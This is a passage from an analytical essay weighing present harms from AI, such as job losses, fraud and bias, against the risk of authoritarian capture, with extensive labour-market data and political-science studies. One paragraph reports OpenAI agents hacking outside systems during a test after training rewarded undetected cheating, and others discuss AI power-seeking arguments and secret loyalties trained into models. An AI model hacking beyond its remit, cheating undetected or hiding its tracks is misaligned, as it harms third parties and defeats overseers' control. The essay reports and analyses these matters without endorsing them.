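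Goldstein and Salib argue that markets and democracy are the best way to govern even a far future with advanced AI and settlements in space. They reject the idea that, if a permanent regime is possible, people with good values should be put in charge before anyone worse takes over. They compare today's pessimists to Marx, who identified real dangers in early industry but failed to foresee how liberal societies would respond, for example by building welfare states.

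Their argument about correcting mistakes is especially relevant to capture. Voters can notice that things are going badly and remove the people in charge, even if they don't know which policy is best. This ability becomes more valuable if dictators live longer and bad policies become easier to entrench. Elections, separated powers and individual rights also make it harder for any institution to become dominant.

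Goldstein and Salib illustrate the case against a well-meaning seizure of power with invented numbers. Suppose a virtuous group has a 20 per cent chance of success, and that success would achieve half the value of the best possible future, while failure would achieve nothing. The expected value is 0.20 × 50, or 10 per cent of the maximum. A liberal society that was certain to achieve 45 per cent would be far better. With the other numbers unchanged, the seizure would have the higher expected value if its chance of success were above 90 per cent, but people who want to seize power have a motive to overrate both their chances and their own virtue.

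They have a related worry about the "long reflection", a proposal that humanity should take time, perhaps centuries, to work out what a good future would be before making irreversible choices. An economy that grows by 3 per cent a year becomes more than 350 times larger in 200 years, which would transform society before the reflection was over. Somebody would need enormous power to hold back that growth, so Caplan's warning about world government applies here too.

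*Liberalism Forever* makes a better case for preserving liberal institutions than for expecting them to survive. Goldstein and Salib see no obvious path from advanced AI in a liberal democracy to a dominant institution, partly because democratic rules are meant to prevent one. But someone who stages a coup has already decided to break those rules. Their argument is also less reassuring about countries that are autocracies when advanced AI arrives.

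### Would a captured future have to be bad?

People living under an AI-backed regime might still be materially better off than they are today. Suppose AI makes the economy a hundred times larger and the ruler keeps 98 per cent of it. If the population stayed the same, the remaining 2 per cent would give people twice as much on average as they have now. The ruler could end poverty with a tiny fraction of his wealth, and even a selfish ruler might do so once he had no other use for the money.

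Caplan's chapter gives this hope some support. He argues that totalitarian governments needed only a small fraction of their brutality to stay in power, and used the rest mainly to turn ordinary people into willing servants. A ruler who only wanted to stay in power, and had machines to serve him, would have less reason to change people in this way.

Much would therefore depend on who seized power. Ideological fanaticism was a major driver of eight of the ten greatest atrocities since 1800, according to *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*. A commenter on that post argues that people who just want to conquer might reconsider or compromise, and would have no intrinsic wish to make anyone suffer forever. A fanatic might have that wish, and a richer economy would give him more means to act on it.

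Even under a mild ruler, people would have no way to make his generosity continue, because he, unlike Oman's rulers, would have little reason to fear rebellion. His honest mistakes could also become permanent. If a kind ruler had been able to make his laws permanent in 1700, he might have made sure everyone was fed but still kept slavery.

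## How large are job losses and other present harms so far?

AI has not caused mass unemployment so far. The American unemployment rate was 4 per cent in November 2026. The OECD's *The employment impact of AI*, published in December, found no widespread displacement in the 14 mostly rich countries it covered. The clearest damage is to young people trying to start careers in jobs that AI can partly do, such as software development and customer service. Economists disagree about how much of that damage AI caused.

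### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas tracks the job cuts that American employers announce and the reasons they give. Employers blamed AI for 38,579 cuts in May 2026, 1,265 in October and 20,992 in November, according to IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs* (2026). The total for the first 11 months of 2026 was 142,393. The total for all of 2025 was 54,836, according to Outlook Business' *AI Overtakes All Other Reasons For US Job Cuts* (2026).

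Companies gave AI as the reason for about a fifth of job cuts in 2026. But *Nos EUA, cortes de vagas saltam 71%* (Folha de Pernambuco, 2026) reports that total cuts were 41 per cent lower than in the same months of 2025, so some companies may be citing AI for cuts they would have made anyway.

Goldman Sachs's own count of layoffs reached 208,000 between May 2023 and October 2026, or roughly one American worker in 800, according to Lichtenberg's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). The two counts overlap to an unknown extent, so Infobae's *Goldman Sachs contó 208.000 despidos en Estados Unidos* (2026) warns against adding them together.

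Both counts miss companies that shrink by not replacing people who leave. They also rely on what executives choose to say. Brookings, a Washington think tank, points out in a review of the research that blaming AI sounds better than admitting to overhiring after the pandemic.

Goldman also estimated the net effect on employment as a loss of about 16,000 jobs a month in April and 11,000 in June. Fortune (2026) explained that the bank inferred the April figure instead of counting jobs, and did not fully allow for hiring to build data centres. Goldman now puts construction jobs linked to data centres at 319,000 above their normal trend since 2022. Most of that work ends when the building is finished, and it does little for a call-centre worker who cannot retrain as an electrician.

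### What employers and workers report

In surveys, employers mostly say that AI has made little difference to their staffing. In an OECD survey of more than 8,000 employers, 11 per cent of firms that use AI had cut staff in the past year and 39 per cent had added staff, according to Infobae. Firms that did not use AI were about as likely to have made cuts (12 per cent). Only 9 per cent of the AI users that made cuts, or about 1 per cent of all AI users, said AI had played a major role. The hiring among AI users doesn't show that AI creates jobs, since successful firms may be quicker to adopt it.

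The US Census Bureau's business survey produced similar results. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that between November 2025 and February 2026, 2.0 per cent of businesses said AI had reduced their employment over the previous six months, 2.3 per cent said it had increased it and the rest reported no change. These figures count businesses, so they don't measure how many jobs each one gained or lost. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports that nine in ten of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia saw no effect on employment over three years.

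A European survey by the employment law firm Littler had much worse results. Of nearly 500 executives, lawyers and personnel managers, 28 per cent reported workforce cuts linked to AI, up from 13 per cent in 2025, and 32 per cent reported reduced hiring, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Eurozone workers see AI gains but fear job losses*. But the question included cuts companies made because they expected to use AI later. People who answer an employment law firm's survey may also be unusually likely to be dealing with redundancies.

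Workers report more job losses from AI than companies announce. In a poll of 1,250 employed Americans, about 3 per cent said they had lost a job because of AI since 2023, and 6 per cent said they had taken a role that AI created, according to Fortune's *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (2026). Applied to the whole workforce, 3 per cent would be about five million people, 24 times Goldman's count. Company announcements probably miss many losses, and some workers probably blame AI for losses it did not cause. The poll also left out people who were still unemployed.

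### Young workers in exposed jobs

Payroll records are better evidence than announcements or opinions because they show whom companies employ. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP that cover between 3.5 and 5 million American workers a month. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, meaning how much language models could do or speed up their tasks.

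From November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by 11 per cent in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by 10 per cent in the other three. Their employment in the exposed jobs was 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). This gap was 15 per cent in July 2025, the last month covered by the first version of the study. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

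Companies mostly reduced the number of young people they hired and did not dismiss more of them. Young workers in the most exposed jobs became less likely to leave or lose them. Employment fell most in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, and was flat or rose where they use it mainly to help with their own work. One would expect this pattern if AI were responsible, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that it was.

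They have good reasons for caution. Exposed occupations boomed during the pandemic, so part of the later decline was a reversal. Relative to the least exposed fifth of occupations, the most exposed fifth gained about 13 percentage points by mid-2020 and then lost about 30, ending 17 points below where they started. Exposed jobs also tend to require degrees, and graduates may have had other problems, such as disrupted schooling. Adjusting for education halves the estimated relative decline since 2022, from 18 points to 9. But this adjustment may also remove some of AI's effect, because AI is good at the kind of knowledge taught in textbooks and so could affect graduates more.

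The ADP sample also overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13 points in the ADP data but only 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, and that smaller gap could easily be due to chance. The two sources give very similar results for professional, information and financial services, and differ mainly in education, health and public administration.

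AI may harm older workers less often than younger ones, but for longer. Goldman Sachs studied more than 15,000 Americans who lost their jobs between 2016 and 2025, and classified some as probably displaced by AI based on their occupation, their industry and whether the employer had abolished the position. From 2025 onwards, this group took about a month longer to find work than other laid-off people, according to UA.News' *Goldman Sachs finds longer job searches after AI-related layoffs*. The delay was about five weeks for those aged 35 and over and three weeks for younger people. Because nobody asked these workers whether they had lost their jobs to AI, some are probably misclassified.

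### Why the whole labour market looks calm

The Budget Lab at Yale takes a broader approach, measuring how fast the mix of occupations is changing. One way to measure this is to add up the changes in every occupation's share of employment, ignoring plus and minus signs, and halve the total. If clerks fell from 10 to 8 per cent of workers while electricians rose from 5 to 7 per cent, the result would be 2 per cent. Brookings reported earlier in 2026 that the pace of change had not increased since ChatGPT's release. Over three years, the mix had changed about as fast as it did after commercial computers arrived in 1984 and the commercial internet in 1996.

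This is compatible with the payroll study. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10 per cent of the ADP sample, and about 57 per cent of them worked in the two most exposed groups in 2022. Even if AI caused the whole shortfall in their employment, the loss would be little more than 1 per cent of the sample's jobs (0.10 × 0.57 × 0.21 ≈ 0.012). A measure of the whole economy could easily miss a loss of that size and look reassuring while one group is doing badly.

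Other studies disagree because they look at different people. Brookings cites one that found that unemployment had risen less among workers in occupations exposed to AI than among other workers. But government surveys classify unemployed people by their last job, so this kind of comparison can miss graduates who have never had a job, and whom companies have stopped hiring. *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation* (Ahn and Carollo, 2026) also used national survey data but looked at movements between jobs. It found that the chances of finding a job or switching to a new one had fallen more for workers with high exposure to AI than for others.

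Studies also measure exposure to AI in different ways. Some clerical occupations rank high on how much of their work AI could do but low on how much their workers use it, so a study's results can depend on which measure it uses.

The main disagreement is about causes. Some economists blame rising interest rates, because job advertisements in exposed occupations began to fall in 2022, when rates were rising and before ChatGPT was released. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap for young workers kept widening long after rates had peaked, and that adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates hardly changes the result. Their reply is fairly convincing about interest rates, but it doesn't rule out every other cause.

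### How much of the change is due to AI?

A quarter of American businesses now use AI and 28 per cent expect to within six months, according to Census Bureau figures reported by Lichtenberg. More than 60 per cent of computing and publishing firms use it. The rise since 2023 looks steeper than it was because the bureau began asking about AI use in any part of the business in November 2025, and measured use jumped from about 10 to 18 per cent.

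Businesses that use AI have not necessarily reorganised around it. Fewer than 10 per cent of people use generative AI for work every day, according to OECD figures in Nairametrics' *AI use at work remains below 10% despite global adoption surge* (2026). The OECD estimates that adoption so far could add 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points a year to productivity growth, but says these gains are not yet fully visible in economic data. In the third quarter of 2026, output per hour in American businesses outside farming was 2.1 per cent higher than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. That growth rate was at the low end of the range for the past two years, which is evidence against AI already replacing workers on a large scale.

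Workers' share of American income is falling. Pay and benefits made up 49.6 per cent of gross domestic income in the third quarter, the International Business Times reported in December. That puts 2026 on course to be the first year since records began in 1929 in which the share is below half. The fall is also relevant to capture, given Drago and Laine's argument about taxes.

But workers' share of income began falling long before ChatGPT, and it can fall without anyone losing a job. If workers earn 50 of every 100 dollars and chip company owners then earn one dollar more, the workers' share drops to 49.5 per cent although their pay has not changed. There is no good estimate of how much of the recent fall is due to AI.

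Only the narrower changes can be roughly attributed to AI. Employers blame AI for about a fifth of the job cuts they announced in 2026, but their motives for blaming it make that figure unreliable. Among young workers, between 9 and 18 points of the employment gap are associated with exposure to AI, depending on the adjustment for education, and AI could have caused fewer than 9 of those points. Across the economy, AI's effect on employment so far is probably well under 1 per cent.

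### Fraud, bias and harm to users

AI does damage beyond targeting errors in war, for example by making impersonation easier. In early 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of the engineering firm Arup sent criminals about $25 million after a video call in which the other participants were AI-generated imitations of colleagues.

Bias can affect far more people, with much less harm to each. In 2024, Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan of the University of Washington tested how three language models ranked job applications, changing only the names on the CVs. The models significantly favoured names associated with white people in 85 per cent of the tests. How many applicants lose a job this way depends on how employers use the rankings.

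Chatbots may also harm vulnerable users. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent each week. Many of them would have been suicidal even if they had never used ChatGPT, and the estimate does not show how often the chatbot's answers helped or harmed them.

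### Is a peak in sight?

Most forecasters expect the largest job losses to come later, but they disagree widely about the scale.

| Date | Source | Forecast | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Amodei | AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years | Very rapid progress and adoption |
| August 2025 | Goldman | 6 to 7 per cent of American workers displaced, with a range of 3 to 14 per cent | Widespread adoption that eventually raises productivity by 15 per cent |
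| Early 2026 | Yotzov and colleagues | Employment 0.7 per cent lower after three years | Executives' expectations for their own firms |
| October 2026 | Goldman | Up to 9 per cent displaced, and slower hiring lowers employment by another 3 per cent | The same 15 per cent rise in productivity |
| December 2026 | OECD | Over the next year, 9 per cent of firms using AI expect it to reduce their staff and 19 per cent expect it to increase them | Employers' expectations |

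Goldman's 9 per cent displacement figure is about 15 million people over ten years, according to IBTimes UK's *'AI Labor Disruption'* (2026). That would average 125,000 a month, though many of these people would find other work.

Employers' predictions of job losses from AI have been too high. McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts* (2026) reports that 32 per cent of survey respondents in 2025 expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce, but a year later only 14 per cent said it had. Now 39 per cent expect reductions in the coming year. If that forecast is too high by the same proportion, about 17 per cent will see them. But AI systems are improving fast, so last year's error may be a poor guide to this year's.

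The losses may also arrive suddenly. Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*, reports that Goldman's Joseph Briggs found companies have tended to automate during recessions. The share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerks and machine operators, held steady while the economy grew, but dropped in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020 and did not recover afterwards. In 25 occupations that earlier technologies had disrupted, employment fell by an extra 4 per cent over five years for every percentage point that national unemployment rose.

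On this view, the calm of 2026 is weak evidence of what AI will do to jobs in a downturn. US payrolls fell by 6,000 in November, though economists had expected a gain of 90,000. One bad month doesn't establish a recession, but a recession could bring forward several years of AI-related job losses.

When the harm peaks also depends on what is measured, because the number of people out of work can keep rising after layoffs have peaked. Suppose AI displaces 100,000 people a month and each takes six months to find work. About 600,000 are then out of work at any time. If displacement fell to 80,000 a month but the search for work lengthened to ten months, that number would rise to 800,000.

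The indicators conflict. Layoffs that employers blame on AI peaked in May and rose again in November after three low months. Between July and September, the gap in job advertisements between the occupations most and least exposed to AI narrowed from 40 to 29 per cent, according to Revelio Labs' *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026). But the payroll gap for young workers was still widening in June, when the latest data end.

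Evidence that job losses had peaked would be convincing only if the number of newly displaced workers and the number still looking for work both fell for a couple of years while businesses greatly increased their use of AI. If adoption had only stalled, losses could resume when it picked up. And if companies do save their automation for recessions, nobody could be confident that the worst had passed until after the next one.

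## Why do some say present harms should come first?

*AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty, 2025) argues that the greatest immediate risk from AI may be that workers lose their agency and economic dignity, and that safety researchers have neglected this while studying misuse and threats to human survival. This goes further than saying that job losses are serious, which a funder can accept without thinking they matter more than the danger of dictatorship.

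Their economic argument starts with household planning. People save while they work and spend the savings in retirement, which is much easier if they can roughly predict their earnings. If AI makes careers unpredictable, people may cut their spending before they lose a job. Hazra and colleagues also call AI companies "extractive institutions", the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's term for arrangements that concentrate wealth and power in a few hands. Once machines supply a skill cheaply, people with that skill earn less, while investors keep the gains.

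The paper recommends support for displaced workers, payments to people whose work trained the models, and wider participation in AI policy so that companies do not write their own rules. It makes a good case that safety researchers should care about work, but a weaker one that work should come first. For example, it cites a 21 per cent fall in job posts for writing and coding after ChatGPT appeared, which does not show how many people lost income. It also does not directly compare harms to workers with authoritarian capture, so the case for putting jobs first has to rest on more general arguments.

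### Harms that researchers can observe

Researchers can study the victims of present harms directly, which they cannot do for a capture that has not happened. For example, they can interview a displaced translator, check her pay and compare her with translators who kept their jobs.

El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, uses this difference to rank AI risks. Level 1 contains observable risks, such as job displacement and bias, which the paper says governments should deal with first. Level 2 contains speculative ones, such as misaligned superintelligence and AI that keeps improving itself. El Louadi argues that nobody has seen an intelligence explosion in the 60 years since the mathematician I. J. Good described one. The paper adds that companies are spending more on research for smaller gains, and that people still design every major advance.

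Some of that evidence is out of date. By autumn 2026, METR attributed most of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to the company's use of AI. During a test in July, OpenAI agents hacked into outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Breakthrough Journal denies that the agents acted of their own will and blames training that rewarded undetected cheating. But someone plotting to seize power could use agents that hack and hide their tracks, whether or not the agents have a will of their own.

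El Louadi's ranking also supports the other side more than it first appears to. It puts power concentration in Level 1, next to job displacement, on the grounds that four firms control 90 per cent of computing power. Its figure for the "current impact" of displacement, more than 300 million jobs at risk, is itself a forecast. If that counts as evidence, forecasts about power should too. The two risks differ in the ranking on tractability, which El Louadi rates high for displacement and low for power concentration, with little argument for either rating.

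The philosopher David Thorstad is a more careful sceptic. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) examines the argument that AI systems would seek power because power helps with almost any goal. Money helps with most of Thorstad's goals too, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. To predict catastrophe, one would have to show that AI systems would want power enough to permanently disempower humanity for it. Thorstad finds that neither the informal arguments nor the best-known mathematical theorem shows this.

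This is a strong objection to one argument for AI takeover, but most of it doesn't apply to capture by people. Thorstad is right that very few people want to rule the world, but capture needs only one person in the right position. If only 2 per cent of people within reach of absolute power would try to take it, the chance that at least one of 50 such people would try is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 per cent. We also don't need a theorem to establish the motive, because history provides many examples of people who wanted to rule without limits.

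Two of Thorstad's demands do apply to capture. Larger claims on public attention need stronger arguments, and a threat deserves less concern if it has an easy fix. A researcher who fears an automated army should explain why a government could not build machines that refuse illegal orders. Forethought answers that a powerful president might prevent this. Thorstad also notes that doubts about speculative threats make work on poverty and global health relatively more attractive. Helping displaced workers in rich countries would have to compete with those causes too.

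### Relief can be tested

A government that funds relief from present harms can find out within a few years what worked, then expand it and drop what failed. It is much harder to tell whether a safeguard against dictatorship worked, because a country that stayed democratic might have done so without it.

Much of the evidence on relief comes from Trade Adjustment Assistance, an American programme for workers who lost their jobs to foreign competition. Its record on retraining is mixed. In 2012 the research firm Mathematica found that, in the fourth year after losing their jobs, participants earned about $3,300 less than similar unemployed workers. The firm estimated the programme's net cost to society at around $54,000 per participant.

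Benjamin Hyman's *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2018) found much more favourable results. Some officials who decided on applications were stricter than others, so Hyman could compare workers who happened to get a lenient official with those who got a strict one. Over ten years, those who received help earned about $50,000 more in total, although their yearly advantage faded. Hyman's method better separates the programme's effect from differences between the workers. Training also keeps people out of work at first, so a four-year study may count most of the cost but miss some of the gain.

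In a later randomised trial of the main federal programmes for job seekers, Mathematica found that one-to-one help from staff raised earnings, but that access to funding for training added little or nothing in the first two and a half years. Courses designed for a particular industry's needs have done better. Lawrence Katz and colleagues reviewed randomised trials of such courses in *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (2022) and found that they raised earnings by 12 to 34 per cent. But these programmes screened their applicants and served people on low wages, so a redundant accountant of 50 might gain much less.

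Wage insurance makes up part of the difference when a displaced worker takes a job that pays less. The American version covered people aged 50 and over and paid half the difference, up to $10,000 over two years. Someone whose pay fell from $50,000 to $42,000 would have received $4,000 a year. In *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (2024), Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive compared workers on either side of the age limit. Eligible workers found jobs sooner and earned about $18,000 more over four years, and the programme paid for itself. A Canadian trial in the 1990s offered to replace 75 per cent of lost earnings for up to two years, but it only slightly increased full-time employment.

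All these programmes helped people who could move into jobs that still needed workers. If AI learns new occupations as fast as people retrain for them, past results will overstate how well such programmes work. Wage insurance also does nothing for young people whom companies never hired, the group with the clearest losses so far, because they have no earlier wage to insure.

Feedback makes the relief of present harms easier to improve, but not more important. A funder who supported only measurable work would ignore rare disasters, however terrible. Some work against capture can also be tested. For example, one team can train a secret loyalty into a model and see whether another team finds it.

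### What is owed to people already harmed

Some moral philosophers think priorities should not depend only on adding up benefits. Contractualists, who follow T. M. Scanlon, ask what each person could reasonably object to and compare those objections one by one.

Suppose a funder has $10 million. They could give $10,000 each to 1,000 displaced call-centre workers, or cut the chance of capture in a country of 50 million people by one in 10,000. If we add up the benefits, the second option is better, because on average it would spare 5,000 people from living under a dictatorship. But on some versions of contractualism, the workers have stronger claims, because each of them has already suffered a loss, while each citizen would get only a tiny reduction in risk.

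The workers may also have a claim to compensation that future victims of capture do not yet have. Hazra and colleagues argue that AI companies should pay for the work they train on, through licences that creators negotiate collectively. If an illustrator's drawings helped to train the system that replaced her, she is owed something that a stranger with the same income is not.

But this debt falls mainly on those who profited. It is a good reason to tax AI companies or make them pay for licences, but a much weaker reason for a charity with no stake in AI to choose displaced workers over anyone else. The argument also doesn't always favour workers over victims of repression. The people whom police detained with the help of IJOP in Xinjiang or Sfera in Moscow are also identifiable, and most of them have lost more than a job.

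It is also odd to discount the 50 million citizens because each faces only a small risk. If capture happened, it would affect all of them at once, and each would then have a far stronger complaint than someone who had lost $10,000. They are "statistical" victims only because nobody knows yet whether capture will happen. The justice argument is more persuasive against claims on behalf of people in the distant future, who may never exist.

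### Who gains from talk of distant danger?

El Louadi follows Meredith Whittaker and Shoshana Zuboff, two critics of the technology industry, in calling the fear of extinction an ideological distraction. On this account, dominant companies present themselves as the only people who understand the danger, which helps them escape competition and privacy law. The public then accepts present harms as necessary to avoid an apocalypse. *AI Risks* (Schneier on Security, 2023) had already described the debate as a battle between factions, some of them motivated by revenue.

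Companies do have such motives, but so do the people who dismiss the danger. New Humanist's *He who fights monsters... and AI* mentions Peter Thiel, who has invested in Palantir and OpenAI and has warned that fear could lead to overregulation. Warnings about job losses can serve a company too. When Amodei predicts that many office jobs will disappear, he is also telling investors how much work his product might do. These motives are reasons to check the claims, but they don't show that the claims are false.

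The distraction argument works better against fears of rogue superintelligence than against fears of capture, because people who fear capture suspect AI companies, among others. Some critics of superintelligence talk also worry about capture. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) complains that malicious superintelligence and killer robots have overshadowed political and economic risks. He then explores the risk that AI with human-level general ability concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions. A piece in Breakthrough Journal similarly argues that the focus on extinction has diverted attention from how people might misuse AI.

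AI companies can choose which potential authoritarians to warn about. Amodei's ranking, which puts China first and AI companies last, suits an American AI company. Funders should therefore be wary of letting companies decide which routes to authoritarian capture deserve study.

### Job losses as a route to capture

Relief and the prevention of capture, which have been rivals in each argument so far, would overlap if neglected job losses helped bring authoritarians to power.

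In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive risks from accumulative ones. A decisive risk is a sudden, overwhelming event, such as a superintelligent system seizing control. An accumulative risk builds up from smaller harms that weaken institutions and make one another worse, until a shock that society would once have survived causes a collapse. For example, fraud might reduce trust in what people see while job losses reduce trust in the government. A disputed election might then do far more damage than it would have ten years earlier. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) also warns of systemic failures as institutions come to rely on AI.

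If catastrophe can build up this way, dealing with present harms is one way to prevent it. Hazra and colleagues come close to saying so when they warn, citing Kulveit and colleagues, that replacing human labour could weaken people's control over society. But almost any harm could contribute to a collapse in some way, so the idea helps set priorities only where there is evidence for each step. Researchers have studied one possible step, from automation to votes for the radical right, in some detail.

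### Robots and the radical right

Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2019), in *We Were the Robots*, studied elections in 14 Western European countries between 1993 and 2016. They estimated each region's exposure to industrial robots from the industries it had specialised in beforehand, then compared regions within the same country and election. A booming economy affects votes and also leads firms to buy more robots, so they predicted each country's robot adoption from the pace of adoption in other countries.

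One standard deviation more exposure in a region raised the radical-right vote share by 1.8 percentage points, a large increase relative to the average share of 5.7 per cent. The economists also estimated individual exposure for about 100,000 survey respondents, based on their age, sex, education and the jobs that had been common in their region. One standard deviation more exposure raised a person's probability of voting for the radical right by 1.3 or 2.8 percentage points, depending on how the economists measured which jobs robots could do.

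Left-wing parties gained no votes from automation, although their promises of redistribution might be expected to appeal to people who lose out to it. The mainstream left may have lost votes. People more exposed to automation were less likely to have a permanent contract and less satisfied with their government and with democracy. The published version, *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (2021), found that the effect on radical-right support remained after accounting for hostility to immigrants, cultural traditionalism and globalisation.

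This is fairly strong evidence that robots affected how people voted, but it is not evidence that they explain the rise of the radical right. Stanig told PsyPost that the study should not be taken to mean that economic distress is the only or main cause.

### Does AI have the same effect?

Studies of AI and voting contradict one another.

| Study | Where | What the researchers measured | Result |
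|---|---|---|---|
| *How does AI automation impact workers’ political behaviour?* | 26 European countries | How far AI patents overlap with the tasks in a person's job | More exposure went with more support for the radical right |
| *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) | Western Europe | Exposure of a person's occupation to AI | More exposure went with less support for the populist right and the left, and more for the mainstream right |
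| Antoniades, Balcazar and colleagues (2025), in *The Electoral Consequences of AI Adoption* | United States, 2020 to 2024 | Local vacancies for AI jobs relative to the number of unemployed people | One standard deviation more raised the Democratic presidential vote by 3.4 points |

The American result can be reconciled with the robot studies. Antoniades and colleagues measured jobs that AI created while a Democrat was president. Moderate voters seem to have rewarded the party in office for a good local economy, and AI jobs also attracted graduates, who tend to vote Democratic. If AI starts to destroy more jobs than it creates, the same voters might punish whoever is in power.

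The two European studies differ partly because people exposed to AI do not necessarily lose out to it. A lawyer who expects AI to make her more productive has little reason to be angry. The first study also used surveys from 2016 to 2022, almost all of them from before ChatGPT, so it provides little evidence about how people react to losing work to a language model.

AI also threatens different people from those robots replaced. Muro, Jones and Methkupally (2026), at Brookings, found that 62 of the 100 American counties most exposed to AI voted Democratic in 2024. Office workers in big cities might move to the left or support no party. The 26-country study suggests that exposed workers move to the radical right partly because they blame migration for their problems, and office workers might blame something else.

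Fear of job losses may matter as much as actual losses. *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement* (2026) reports experiments on about 1,200 people each in Britain and the United States. Those who read that AI replaces jobs reported less trust in democracy than those who read that it creates them, and were less willing to engage politically with the future of AI. Reading one text is very different from being laid off, and the effect may not last. But if it does, campaigners who warn of mass unemployment to win support for relief could cause some of the damage they want to prevent.

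### Would relief change votes?

If job losses help the radical right, relief might win some of the votes back. Foster and Frieden, in *Compensation, Austerity, and Populism*, analysed voter surveys and 189 elections in Western Europe between 1990 and 2017. Populist parties of both left and right did worse where governments spent more on labour-market programmes, especially on income for the unemployed. Spending 25 per cent more than average was associated with a fall from 13 to 7 per cent in the probability that an average voter would support a populist party.

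That effect is suspiciously large, and Foster and Frieden do not claim that the spending caused it. Countries with generous benefits also differ in their unions, parties and history. Foster and Frieden's result on cuts is a little more informative because it concerns changes within a country. Baccini and Sattler (2020) also found that austerity increased support for economically nationalist parties in vulnerable regions.

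Gingrich (2019), in *Did State Responses to Automation Matter for Voters?*, found nearly the opposite. Compensation had little effect on how workers exposed to technological change voted, and where spending and labour regulation did matter, they increased populist voting on both left and right. *Labour market policies and support for populist radical right parties* likewise found that strong job protection, or spending on back-to-work schemes, may push some groups further towards the radical right.

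Timing may explain part of the disagreement. According to IFOW, a British research institute on the future of work, the radical right wins over people who fear falling into hardship, while people already in hardship are more likely to withdraw from politics. If so, a benefit that starts after a layoff would help those in need but come too late to reassure the people most likely to change their vote. A guarantee that workers can count on in advance might do more, though none of these studies tested one.

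### From votes to capture

Anger at AI could also become a political cause. Matthew Botvinick, a researcher at Yale and Anthropic, discusses this risk in an essay for Le Grand Continent, *Le populisme IA et la spirale hyperautoritaire* (2026). He is glad that Americans now care about AI safety, but thinks much of the debate has turned into indignation at data centres and company bosses. The main theme of the debate, which he says dominated the midterm campaign, is that a few corrupt oligarchs have taken over the government. The left-wing senator Bernie Sanders and the nationalist Steve Bannon spoke one after the other at an event in Washington in September. Botvinick warns that this anger could bring to power people who would use AI to dominate everyone.

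A backlash against AI companies could plausibly end in capture this way, because a leader who won office by promising to control them would have a popular excuse for taking over their systems. But Botvinick, though writing in a personal capacity, works for one of the companies that people are angry with, and anger at powerful companies is often justified. Savage Minds' *AI Populism is Coming* points out that populists could also offer a serious programme, with funds for displaced workers and a say in how employers use AI. It cites a March 2026 poll in which 57 per cent of American voters thought the risks of AI outweighed its benefits, and voters trusted neither party to handle it.

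An election victory for the radical right falls far short of authoritarian capture. Bertram (2026), in *Into the darkness?*, fears that such parties will inherit states whose mainstream politicians have already weakened human rights and criminalised protesters. That would make backsliding easier. But Bertram lists Giorgia Meloni, whom Italians can vote out, alongside Xi Jinping, who never faced a competitive election. In Poland, the nationalist Law and Justice party spent eight years weakening the courts and then lost power at the 2023 election.

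We can use invented numbers to illustrate how often relief might prevent capture. Suppose a radical-right party is equally likely to finish anywhere between 20 points behind its main rival and 20 points ahead. Suppose also that job losses move 1.8 per cent of voters from the rival to the party. This shifts the gap by 3.6 points, which changes the winner in 9 per cent of elections (3.6 ÷ 40). If relief prevents half of that shift, it changes the winner in 4.5 per cent. If one such government in 20 would capture the state, relief prevents capture in about 0.2 per cent of elections (0.045 × 0.05).

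That is a valuable reduction in risk for a whole country, especially as relief also helps the workers. If AI moved five times as many votes as robots did, the figure would be about 1 per cent. If Gingrich is right that compensation hardly changes votes, it would be close to zero. Relief would also do little to prevent capture by people who do not need to win an election, such as the rulers of an autocracy or the head of an AI company.

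## Why do others say capture must be addressed before it is acute?

Relief for displaced workers would leave most routes to capture open, so preventing capture would also take work aimed at those routes. The severity of capture alone doesn't mean this work must start now. If astronomers found an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 300 years, it might be best to track it and let later generations with better rockets deflect it. Those who want early action on capture have to show that delay would make it harder to prevent.

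### While rulers still need consent

A legislature can limit a president's control of military AI while the president still needs its votes and money. A ruler who no longer answered to the courts or the legislature would have no reason to accept a new limit.

But 80,000 Hours warns that a later ruler could also remove existing limits. The Pentagon, for example, worked under Anthropic's restrictions for more than a year before demanding that the company drop them. An early safeguard is much more valuable if it is hard to remove. Safeguards can become harder to remove over time, because judges, officers and officials who have worked with a rule for ten years may defend it.

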